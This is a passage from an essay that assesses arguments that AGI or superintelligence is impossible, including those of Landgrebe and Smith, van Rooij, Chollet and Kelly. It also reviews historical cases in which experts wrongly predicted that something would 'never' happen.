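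In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out the serious flaw in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce Dr Ingenia's task with examples of human behaviour, but their formal proof lets the examples come from any source, as long as a computer can generate them reasonably quickly. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is a source no fast method can learn from.

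Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that researchers use to test image recognition. The same mathematics would then show that no program can learn to label those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some rules are easy to follow but impossibly hard to learn from examples. An encryption function can be one of these, because its outputs look random to anyone without the key.

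Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues emphasize the condition that a computer can generate the examples quickly. That condition excludes some sources, but not the code-making functions. People can also respond sensibly to an unlimited variety of situations, and one could defend the theorem by saying that no narrower description of the source would therefore do. But unlimited variety is compatible with a great deal of structure. Infinitely many English sentences follow the same grammar, and a person can play endless games of chess under a few pages of rules.

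Language models provide more direct evidence. Predicting the next word that a person will write is a case of predicting behaviour from a situation, and the theorem's target is only slightly better than chance. GPT-3 already guessed the next token better than people do, whereas a random choice among tens of thousands of tokens would almost never be right. So human writing, at least, is not one of the sources too hard to learn from. Writing may be only a small part of human behaviour, but the theorem gives no reason to think the rest is any harder to learn.

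Guerzhoy considers how somemight repair the proof. They would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done. They would then have to account for every learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks for image recognition learn quickly partly because their design suits natural images, and a proof would have to show that no design suits human behaviour in the same way. More narrowly, they could look for some part of human behaviour that can't be learned. People can follow complicated procedures, for example, and perhaps some of these are as unpredictable as a code. But people usually need pen and paper for such procedures, and if the examples a machine learns from include the written steps, the procedure may be easy to learn.

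The theorem also applies only to machines that learn from examples of what people do. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without examples of human play.

### A world that doesn't repeat itself

The most ambitious argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith, who first set it out in a book in 2022. In the paper they published on 9 October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith describe their claim as universal: no machine will ever achieve AGI. Their reasoning is roughly this:

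1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partly, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

They define a complex system as one that evolves, is never in equilibrium, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. All living things are complex in this sense, and so is most of nature. They add that faster or larger computers wouldn't remove the obstacle, because we would still have no adequate model to run on them.

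The mathematical core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run is the same as the average over many separate runs at a single moment. For example, rolling one fair die every second for a year gives about the same average as rolling millions of fair dice once. When a process is not ergodic, the two averages can differ, so the history of one case may be a poor guide to another.

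Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two numbers is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 50 cents. A few very lucky players account for the high average.

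Machine learning depends on averages too. Developers adjust a network until its average error on the training examples is small, and they treat that figure as an estimate of its average error in use. Statistical theory supports the estimate when the training examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases outside that distribution, so no sample of human life can be adequate and a small training error "provides no guarantee as to future performance".

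That much is correct, and engineers call this problem distribution shift. A system can do very badly when its task changes. The network that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly then failed to find the law of gravity, and Waymo's cars had the same trouble when traffic lights went out across San Francisco.

The argument wrongly infers impossibility from the lack of a guarantee. A student who has worked through every past exam paper has no guarantee of passing an exam with new questions, but many such students pass. To show that machines can't cope with a changing world, Landgrebe and Smith would need a theorem that every possible program must perform badly on the new cases. Their theorem gives conditions that guarantee one kind of success, and it doesn't imply that success is impossible without them. Waymo's cars meet new situations every day with no such guarantee, and they injure far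 fewer people than human drivers do.

A process can also be non-ergodic and still easy to deal with. For example, a bag might hold two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. The average over many draws is 50% heads, but any single run gives either 90% or 10%, so the process isn't ergodic. A program that counts heads in the first twenty tosses will almost certainly identify the coin correctly, because it keeps learning from the run it is in.

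A player can even do well at the gamble itself if she stakes only a quarter of her wealth in each round. A win then multiplies her wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so a win followed by a loss leaves her 1.25% richer. A typical player gains about 0.6% a round instead of losing 5%. The process is still non-ergodic, but a simple calculation is enough to find a sensible strategy. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems and that a model of it doesn't carry over to them. This is fair, but then the difficulty must come from some other feature of complex systems, and ergodicity can't support the conclusion they draw from it.

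The argument is strongest against frozen networks, which Byrnes also criticises. But developers can retrain a model on new cases, let it keep notes or give it access to current information. These methods give the system some way to respond when the world changes, though they don't guarantee good performance.

### Must a machine model the brain to match it?

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument give reasons why a brain is difficult to reproduce. They limit what machines can do only if a machine must reproduce a brain, or at least its behaviour, to do what people do. Other machines show that this is often unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero had a model of Go and did not need to model the people who play it. It was worse at predicting professional players' moves than a network trained on human games, but it played better.

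Landgrebe and Smith think intelligence requires the whole system to function, and they cite the damage that drugs or brain disease can do to thinking. This shows that human thinking depends on many parts of the body working properly, but not that thinking can't happen in some other way. A clockwork clock keeps poor time when its spring is damaged, but a quartz clock has no such spring and keeps better time.

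Landgrebe and Smith also discuss an argument from physics for the opposite conclusion. The brain is a physical system, and computers can in principle simulate any physical system to any accuracy, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. They reply that the claim that computers can simulate every physical system is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the exact state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one possible path through an unpredictable world, so it would be no use for forecasting what happens next.

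Landgrebe and Smith's first two replies are reasonable, and very few people expect anyone to build AGI by simulating every particle in a brain. The third undermines their position. A perfect simulation of a person's brain, connected to a body or just a keyboard, would respond to events as that person does. Like the person, it couldn't forecast an unpredictable world. If people can be intelligent without such forecasts, Landgrebe and Smith can't fairly require them of a machine.

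They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which they call intelligence. Yet they are strict materialists, who believe that the brain is made of ordinary matter, with no soul or other non-physical ingredient. So on their view, some physical systems do cope with a world that never repeats itself, though nobody has given those systems a mathematical model of it or any guarantee of success. A changing world therefore can't be what rules out intelligent machines. For such machines to be impossible, there would have to be something that brains do and computers can't.

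The word "model" in this argument can mean either a description that scientists write down and understand or any program that produces the right behaviour. Nobody can write down a full description of how a person recognises a face, but training produces programs that recognise faces. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a complex system's behaviour might be computable if someone knew all the details, but say that people can't obtain them. They extend this claim to training, saying they "do not think" the human mind can create adequate models of complex systems even with the help of optimisation. Their argument would be a proof only if they had proved this last claim, which they state as an opinion.

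They add that much human skill is unconscious, and that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. This is close to Denning's argument about tacit knowledge. But people who train robots have begun to collect such data, including the examples of recovery from mistakes that helped robots learn to fold clothes.

### A prediction that people can test

Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the paper criticising the tests that developers use to advertise their models, citing contamination and badly designed questions. But they warn that these flaws don't vindicate their thesis, because a flawed test can't show whether a model has an ability. They also grant that models keep making progress, if more slowly, on tests that guard against contamination. Although they complain about errors in AI-written software, they say in a footnote that language models are "very effective and efficient" for writing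 it when people carefully review the output.

They predict that tests will show machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" once testers use non-ergodic data that they keep out of training, renew continuously and protect against optimisation. They think the Apple group's experiments with the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles already make this obvious.

Taken literally, Landgrebe and Smith's prediction had failed before they made it. They report that leading models solved about 23% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test built partly on private code. Models with access to a programming tool also continued random formulas that a computer had just generated. The Apple group's puzzles are also poor support for the prediction, because some had no solution and the models did well on the small ones. Six weeks after Landgrebe and Smith published their paper,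 Anthropic's Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was not in any model's training data.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has exact rules and is not a complex system, whereas their argument concerns open-ended situations such as long conversations, business decisions and busy streets. On this narrower reading, their prediction is still open, and some evidence supports it. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and driverless cars still go wrong at construction sites. But on this reading, the thesis is only that machines will do badly in messy surroundings. To test it, Landgrebe and Smith would have to say in advance how well a machine must do, and in what surroundings, for them to give it up.

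### What the arguments leave open

Unlike the matrix result, none of the three arguments specifies a task and a level of performance that no machine can exceed. Lucas and Penrose compare people with machines that never contradict themselves. Van Rooij and colleagues consider programs that learn human behaviour from examples of it, and Landgrebe and Smith consider modelling the human organism and its surroundings. A machine could instead make mistakes and correct them, learn partly by practice, and work in a way that no person does. Such a machine could outperform people at chemistry, programming or AI research without contradicting any of the theorems involved.

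If Landgrebe and Smith were right that AGI is impossible, superintelligence in the full sense would be impossible too, since it has to exceed people at nearly everything. Machines that far exceed people at many important tasks would still be possible, and in mathematics they may already exist.

The failure of these proofs is not evidence that machines will match people. Guerzhoy shows, in his reply to van Rooij and colleagues, that they have not proved human behaviour too hard to learn, but he adds that nobody has proved it easy enough to learn either.

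## Does the human brain show that it can be done, and could machines go further?

The failure of the impossibility proofs leaves open whether machines can have general intelligence, but the human brain is evidence that they can. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, uses roughly 20 watts of power and produces general intelligence. If the brain is a physical object that obeys the same laws as everything else, then a physical system can be generally intelligent.

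Natural selection produced brains over hundreds of millions of years by keeping whatever variations helped animals leave descendants. So a process can produce intelligence without anyone first understanding how minds work.

The brain is much weaker evidence about how hard it is to build intelligence. It evolved through variations across an enormous number of animals, and may have required a lot of luck. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked about the odds would live on one of those planets, so we can infer little about the odds from our own existence.

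Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does the thinking will reject the argument at the start. Landgrebe, Smith and Penrose can't reject it on that ground, because they all accept that the brain is physical.

### Could a computer do what a brain does?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that brains can't be the only physical objects able to think. In an essay excerpted by the Oxford Martin School, he writes that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal, meaning that a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate anything that the laws of physics require objects to do.

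The idea grew out of a narrower one from the 1930s. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed that a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. In 1985 Deutsch extended this to what is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He showed that an ordinary computer can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. A brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could simulate one and respond as the person with that brain would.

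*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes Deutsch as saying that he proved universality in the 1980s, while Landgrebe and Smith call the principle a conjecture. Both descriptions are partly right. Deutsch's proof assumes quantum theory, and no mathematical proof can establish that quantum theory is a complete description of nature. But quantum theory has passed every test in the chemistry and electricity that brains appear to run on. Anyone who doubts that the principle applies to brains has to suppose that some unknown physics matters there, as Penrose proposed.

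A simulation that is possible in principle may still be too slow to be useful. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), an essay first published in *Wired*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that all computers are equivalent only if time and memory are unlimited. He concludes that a very human-like thought process would need very human-like tissue. He may be right, but a machine can do a person's work without thinking the way a person does, as AlphaGo Zero did.

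Mathematicians have also proved that a neural network with a single layer of internal units, if it has enough of them, can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this removes one possible obstacle, since networks can represent very complicated behaviour, but they object that the theorem doesn't show that training would ever find the numbers that produce the right behaviour. They are correct, and the argument from the brain has a similar limit, because showing that an intelligent machine is possible doesn't show that anyone will find a way to build one.

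### Possible, buildable and built

Nature can make things that people can't, such as stars. A brain is a more encouraging example because it is small, needs little power and consists of common elements. Kelly notes that people already make new humans in nine months. Builders don't know a design that works, but networks that recognise faces, hold conversations and prove theorems are evidence that they can find at least parts of one.

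Whether people build a superintelligence also depends on what they choose to do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each step up. If every company and government permanently stopped short of superintelligence, it would never be built, even though it would still be possible.

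Deutsch also distinguishes whether AGI is possible from when it will arrive. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks*, a summary of one of his talks, he considers AGI inevitable but very hard, and saw no sign that it was imminent.

### Three ways to exceed a person

The brain can't show that anything far beyond human ability is possible, because it is only an example of human ability. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines could go further, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* quotes his argument. Designing machines is a mental task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every mental task could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument assumes a machine already far ahead of people, so it doesn't explain how to build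 the first one.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms superintelligence could take. A machine could do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A large number of minds could work together so well that the group far outperformed any existing organisation. Or a single mind could think better than people do, much as people think better than chimpanzees.

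Speed is the easiest of these to imagine. A machine that thought like a good engineer but a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. But speed helps only with problems that the slower mind could have solved eventually, so a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still not learn algebra.

Adding more people to a problem helps less than one might expect. In *Kasparov versus the World*, an online chess match, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together with the help of four chess masters. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes this to the slowness of speech. Copies of a program could exchange far more information than people can by talking, and training one copy is enough to train them all.

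The most disputed claim is that machines could think better than people. Deutsch himself doubts it, arguing in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can already understand anything that can be understood, so other minds could surpass them only in speed and memory. Even if he is right, a mind a thousand times as fast, with a perfect memory, would be far ahead of any person in practice.

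### Is human ability a natural maximum?

People have already reached the ceiling on some tasks. An attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will ever beat one. In chess, people had not reached the ceiling even after centuries of study. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, and later programs became far stronger than any person. The highest official rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A program rated 3500, as in Byrnes's example, should score about 97% against him at that rating. In Go, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players within days.

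These games have exact rules and a clear winner, so they don't show how much room there is to surpass people in science or politics. They do refute the general claim that nothing can go far beyond the best person at a difficult mental task.

The brain's physical limits also seem to come from biology rather than from any law about thinking. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the brain has to run on the food a person can find. A machine can be as large as a building, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. However, today's chips may need far more power than a brain to do the same work.

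Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre covers 300 kilometres. The parts of a machine could therefore be in different cities and still exchange signals as quickly as opposite sides of a brain do.

Yudkowsky argues that the absence of people with far greater intelligence doesn't show that such intelligence is impossible, because all people are built to nearly the same design. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and that person would rarely pass on the full set, so natural selection could hardly favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore spread to nearly everyone or don't develop at all. This means the differences between people reveal little about what other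 designs could do, just as the abilities of the smartest chimpanzee would have revealed little about whether an ape could reach the Moon.

None of this shows how far machines could surpass people. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, many of Bostrom's examples describe how AI might improve rapidly without giving evidence that it will. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's forecast of rapid growth, but chess and the skull's limit on brain size are still reasons to think that intelligence greater than ours is possible.

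### Is "smarter than people" a meaningful idea?

Kelly's main objection is that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make it smarter than a person. He expects many machines that beat us at particular kinds of thinking, but no single machine that beats us at all of them. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, similarly argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence is a quantity, and notes that experts have proposed about 70 definitions of it.

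They are right that a figure such as "an IQ of 10,000" means nothing, but superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. A machine that does far better than the best people at chemistry, law, programming and nearly every other mental task is superintelligent, even if nobody can combine its results into one number. We could rank such a machine above people, even though we can't rank people and squirrels this way because each is better at some things.

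Kelly's argument therefore depends on his further claim that such a machine can't exist. He argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will do worse than specialised ones. It may well do worse than specialised machines, but it only has to do better than people. Software is also easier to combine than physical machinery, because a program can pass each problem to whichever specialist program handles it best.

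Kelly also argues that intelligence must be finite, because everything else in physics is, and asks why the limit couldn't be us. It could be, but it could also be far above us. The speed of light is finite, for example, yet it is about 24 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Kelly accepts that the chance of a superhuman AI is "greater than zero", so he doesn't rule it out.

### Chollet on surroundings and diminishing returns

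François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, published his own objection in 2017. The essay was titled *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* when Yudkowsky answered it, but the Lifeboat Foundation's page has the milder *implausibility*, which suits the essay better. Chollet accepted that civilisation may eventually create AI more intelligent than a single person, and even wrote that it "will create superhuman AI". But he denied that such a machine could then rapidly build ever more powerful successors on its own.

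Part of Chollet's case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of prediction beats guessing when averaged over every possible world. For example, of all possible sequences of coin tosses that begin with a thousand heads, exactly half have tails next. Chollet took this to mean that no intelligence is truly general, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human.

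Yudkowsky answered with an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives heads a probability of:

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a 5/6 chance. It can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always says 73%. A person is more general still, and will notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. All of these methods need a world with patterns, and ours is full of them. So the theorem doesn't rule out one mind being much more widely useful than another.

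Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive, and a brilliant person 10,000 years ago had no books to learn from. In his view, most of our problem-solving ability lies in civilisation. This is a good reason to doubt that an isolated brain could do much, but an AI system can use the libraries, computers and laboratories that civilisation has already built.

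His point about diminishing returns is stronger. He wrote that scientific progress had been roughly linear despite growing effort. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human institutions. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research becomes harder at a similar rate, better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

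Recent work supports some of this caution. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the process by which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, so there would be infinitely many generations within two years. If each generation takes a full year, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it doesn't become infinite by any fixed date. A true explosion therefore requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero, which is difficult with real factories and training runs. But superintelligence doesn't require an explosion, because ordinary progress would also reach it if it continued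 for long enough.

Chollet now thinks that intelligence has an upper limit and that people are already close to it. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes him describing intelligence as a "conversion ratio", meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into ideas that work in new situations. He says raising this ratio is like "making the ball rounder", so improvements eventually become marginal. He thinks people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory by using tools.

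Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 facts, but a person still can't think about all 500 at once. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depend on many interactions at the same time. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people built. But if every AI system counts as a human tool, no machine could outperform people with tools, whatever it did.

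Small improvements also matter more in long tasks than the picture of a ball suggests, because mistakes compound. If a planner's accuracy at each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of completing 100 dependent steps without a mistake rises from 37% to 90%.

Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When it came out, the best models scored below 1%, and Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that models had improved by October 2026 but were still far from passing. This supports Chollet's claim that people learn new tasks more efficiently than current models do, but it isn't evidence that nothing could learn more efficiently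 than people. Chollet regards language models as a dead end for AGI, but he is trying to build it another way, as described in Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026).

### Waiting for the experiment

Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He writes that cells grow at their own speed, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. The Korea Times cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost. About 80% went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

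Arithmetic supports the general point. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *k* times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If thinking takes 40% of the time needed to develop a new drug and waiting for trials takes the rest, thinking a thousand times faster would make the project only about 1.7 times faster. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress fifty times faster. By the same calculation, everything except thinking would have to take only about 2% of the time. He expected the researchers to choose smaller and quicker experiments, which this calculation leaves out.

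A better scientist can also choose more informative experiments, run many at once and get more out of existing data. Scientists can contribute a great deal even when they account for a small share of the budget. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress that there would have been no bomb without them. The slowness of experiments is a strong reason to doubt that every disease will suddenly be cured, but a weak reason to doubt superintelligence itself. A machine could be far better than people at deciding what to test even if it still had to wait for the results, and in mathematics and much of programming it would hardly have to wait.

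### The parody about supersized machines

In March 2017, a few weeks before Kelly's essay, a group of AI researchers and philosophers released a mock paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. It gives seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, weight or volume. Another is that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. The paper also invokes Gödel's theorem.

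The joke works because cranes and ships already exist. If an argument would also prove that cranes are impossible, it must contain a mistake. The argument that machines can't exceed people because intelligence has several dimensions fails for this reason, since size has several dimensions too. So does the argument that a machine isn't superhuman because a team of a person and a machine must always be better than the machine alone.

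But the parody doesn't answer objections that apply to intelligence and not to size. Engineers knew how to make machines bigger, whereas nobody yet knows how to make one that is better than people at everything. Diminishing returns, slow experiments and the cost of computing could all be obstacles to machine intelligence, even though similar obstacles didn't stop people from building cranes. The same kind of argument could also suggest that machines will outrun light because they have outrun every animal. Physics forbids that, and the parody doesn't show whether something similar limits minds.

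People still use the paper in arguments about AI. A reader of *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* objected that the paper was an April Fools' prank. The essay's author agreed but called the paper a fairly accurate picture of the arguments he had seen. That description is unfair to Chollet, whose best points are about diminishing returns.

### What would have to be true for superintelligence to be impossible

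Brains might depend on something that no manufactured device could use, even one grown from living cells, but nobody has found such a thing. Alternatively, a working design might exist but be too hard for people or the machines they build to ever find. The brain's existence doesn't rule this out, because evolution may have produced it through extraordinary luck.

If people can build a machine that matches them at nearly everything, it becomes much harder to argue that superintelligence is impossible. Something would then have to stop that machine from getting far ahead by running faster, working in large numbers or thinking better. No such barrier exists in chess or Go, so it would have to exist in most other mental tasks. In most fields, the best people would already have to be using the available evidence about as well as possible, and extra speed and extra minds would have to add very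 little. That could be true where every answer has to wait for a slow experiment, but it is hard to believe of mathematics, engineering design or programming, where progress depends much more on how well and how quickly someone thinks.

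## How often have predictions of "never" failed, and what does that record show?

When neither side has a proof, people often argue from history. Experts have said that something would never happen, and then it happened within a few years. Many people conclude from this that today's doubts about machine intelligence deserve little respect. Some of the stories are true, but the experts usually made narrower claims than the popular versions suggest.

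### Three famous denials

The French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835) that because we can perceive the stars only by sight, astronomers could work out their shapes, distances, sizes and movements, but could never study their chemical composition "by any means" (*par aucun moyen*). He also thought their true temperatures would never be known.

In his next paragraph, Comte called it rash to fix the exact limits of any science, and he proposed a rule. By this rule, astronomers would eventually answer any question about the stars that clearly depended only on visual observation, but would never answer one that clearly needed another kind of investigation. If neither was clear, we should suspend judgement. He also expected astronomers to measure the distances of some stars soon, and they did in 1838. His mistake was to think that looking at a star could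 reveal nothing about its chemistry.

*Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) points out that Joseph Fraunhofer had already studied the dark lines in the spectra of the Sun and a few bright stars. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff showed that two of the Sun's lines matched those of sodium in the laboratory. Five years later William Huggins and William Miller reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, four of them by mistake. But astronomers couldn't work out how much of each element a star contains until about a century after Comte's book, because they needed quantum theory and much else first. Comte was wrong to say "never", but he would have been right to say that measuring the amounts would take a long time.

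The American astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more technical case against flying machines. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. If a small model's wings can support four times its weight, a machine twice the size can support only twice its weight, and one four times the size can barely lift itself, let alone a pilot. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb concluded that carrying even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he considered it as well demonstrated as any physical fact that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

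By then the Wright brothers had been flying for more than two years, with a petrol engine and no newly discovered force. Newcomb's scaling law is true, but it compares machines of the same design, and a wing moving twice as fast produces about four times the lift. He knew that speed helped, and estimated that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second, but he couldn't see how anyone would land it.

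Newcomb thought people might eventually fly between continents faster than any bird, using forces discovered in the twentieth century. He wrongly denied that they could fly with the methods they already had, although a denial of that kind is usually safer than saying something will never happen.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about experiments that transformed atoms by firing particles such as protons at them. He called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine", according to a report in The Times quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). He was right about this method. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it brought, but very few protons hit one. If a hit returned 20 times the proton's energy and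 one proton in a million hit, the beam would return 0.002% of the energy put in.

A nuclear reactor needs no beam, because each uranium nucleus split by a neutron releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. The first such chain reaction ran in Chicago in 1942, nine years after the talk. *Nature*'s account, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes both the remark about moonshine and a prediction that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction cites, thinks Rutherford saw the danger of a new weapon and deliberately played down the prospect. If so, the remark doesn't show what he expected.

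### Clarke's law

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected many such cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and divided them into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the critic has all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the critic doesn't allow for decisive facts that are still undiscovered. Clarke put Newcomb in the first group, and Comte and Rutherford in the second.

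His clearest example of a failure of nerve is a 1941 paper by the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated that a rocket would need a million tons of take-off weight for each pound it carried to the Moon and back. By 1962 the correct figure was roughly one ton per pound. Campbell's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would use most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground. Robert Goddard and others had published better calculations years before.

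Clarke based his first law on these cases. Under this law, "a distinguished but elderly scientist" who says that something is possible is "almost certainly right", but one who says that it is impossible is "very probably wrong".

Clarke's law is a good joke about experts, but he didn't count how often they had been right. He also mixed different kinds of claim. He treated Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, as one of the worst offenders. In December 1945 Bush told the Senate that an accurate rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was impossible "for many years". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, so Bush was wrong only if twelve years isn't "many". Clarke also claimed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. No failure could count against this claim, because he could always say that people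 hadn't wanted it enough.

### Denials that nobody made

Some of the most striking quotations may be invented. Many books quote Simon Newcomb as saying in 1902 that heavier-than-air flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* has found no original source for this quotation or for his supposed remark that astronomy was nearly complete.

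In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. This is often misreported as a claim that computers would never play good chess. He was mocking a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to a program from MIT, and some AI researchers treated the game as a refutation of his views. He protested that he had only reported the state of the field.

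Dreyfus also argued more generally that programs following explicit rules would not reproduce human intelligence. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism among its five case studies. He was criticizing a particular method, and today's neural networks learn differently. Simon and Newell's prediction about chess came true 29 years later than they expected.

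### Why a list of failures proves little

Events can disprove a prediction of "never" but can't confirm one, so the predictions that events have settled are all failures. Suppose experts make 1,000 such predictions and 950 are right. A historian who collects only the settled ones will find at most the 50 mistakes, and will see a failure rate of 100% when the true rate is 5%.

A proof can show that a prediction of "never" was right. For more than two thousand years, people tried to square the circle, which means using only a compass and an unmarked ruler to draw a square with the same area as a given circle. These tools can only produce lengths that can be calculated from the starting length by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. A circle of radius 1 requires a square of side √π. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any polynomial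 equation with whole-number coefficients, which means that a compass and ruler cannot produce a length of √π.

Perpetual motion machines are impossible too, because they would have to produce energy from nothing. Yet *Historical Perspective*, an article on a website named after a supposed perpetual motion wheel, retells Newcomb's mistake about flight. The story shows only that a confident expert can be wrong, so people can cite it in support of perpetual motion as easily as any other cause.

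In his 1901 article, Newcomb himself rejected the argument "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", at least for wonders that people had long sought and never found. One of his examples was a Congress-funded expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. The scientists were right, but hardly anyone tells that story today.

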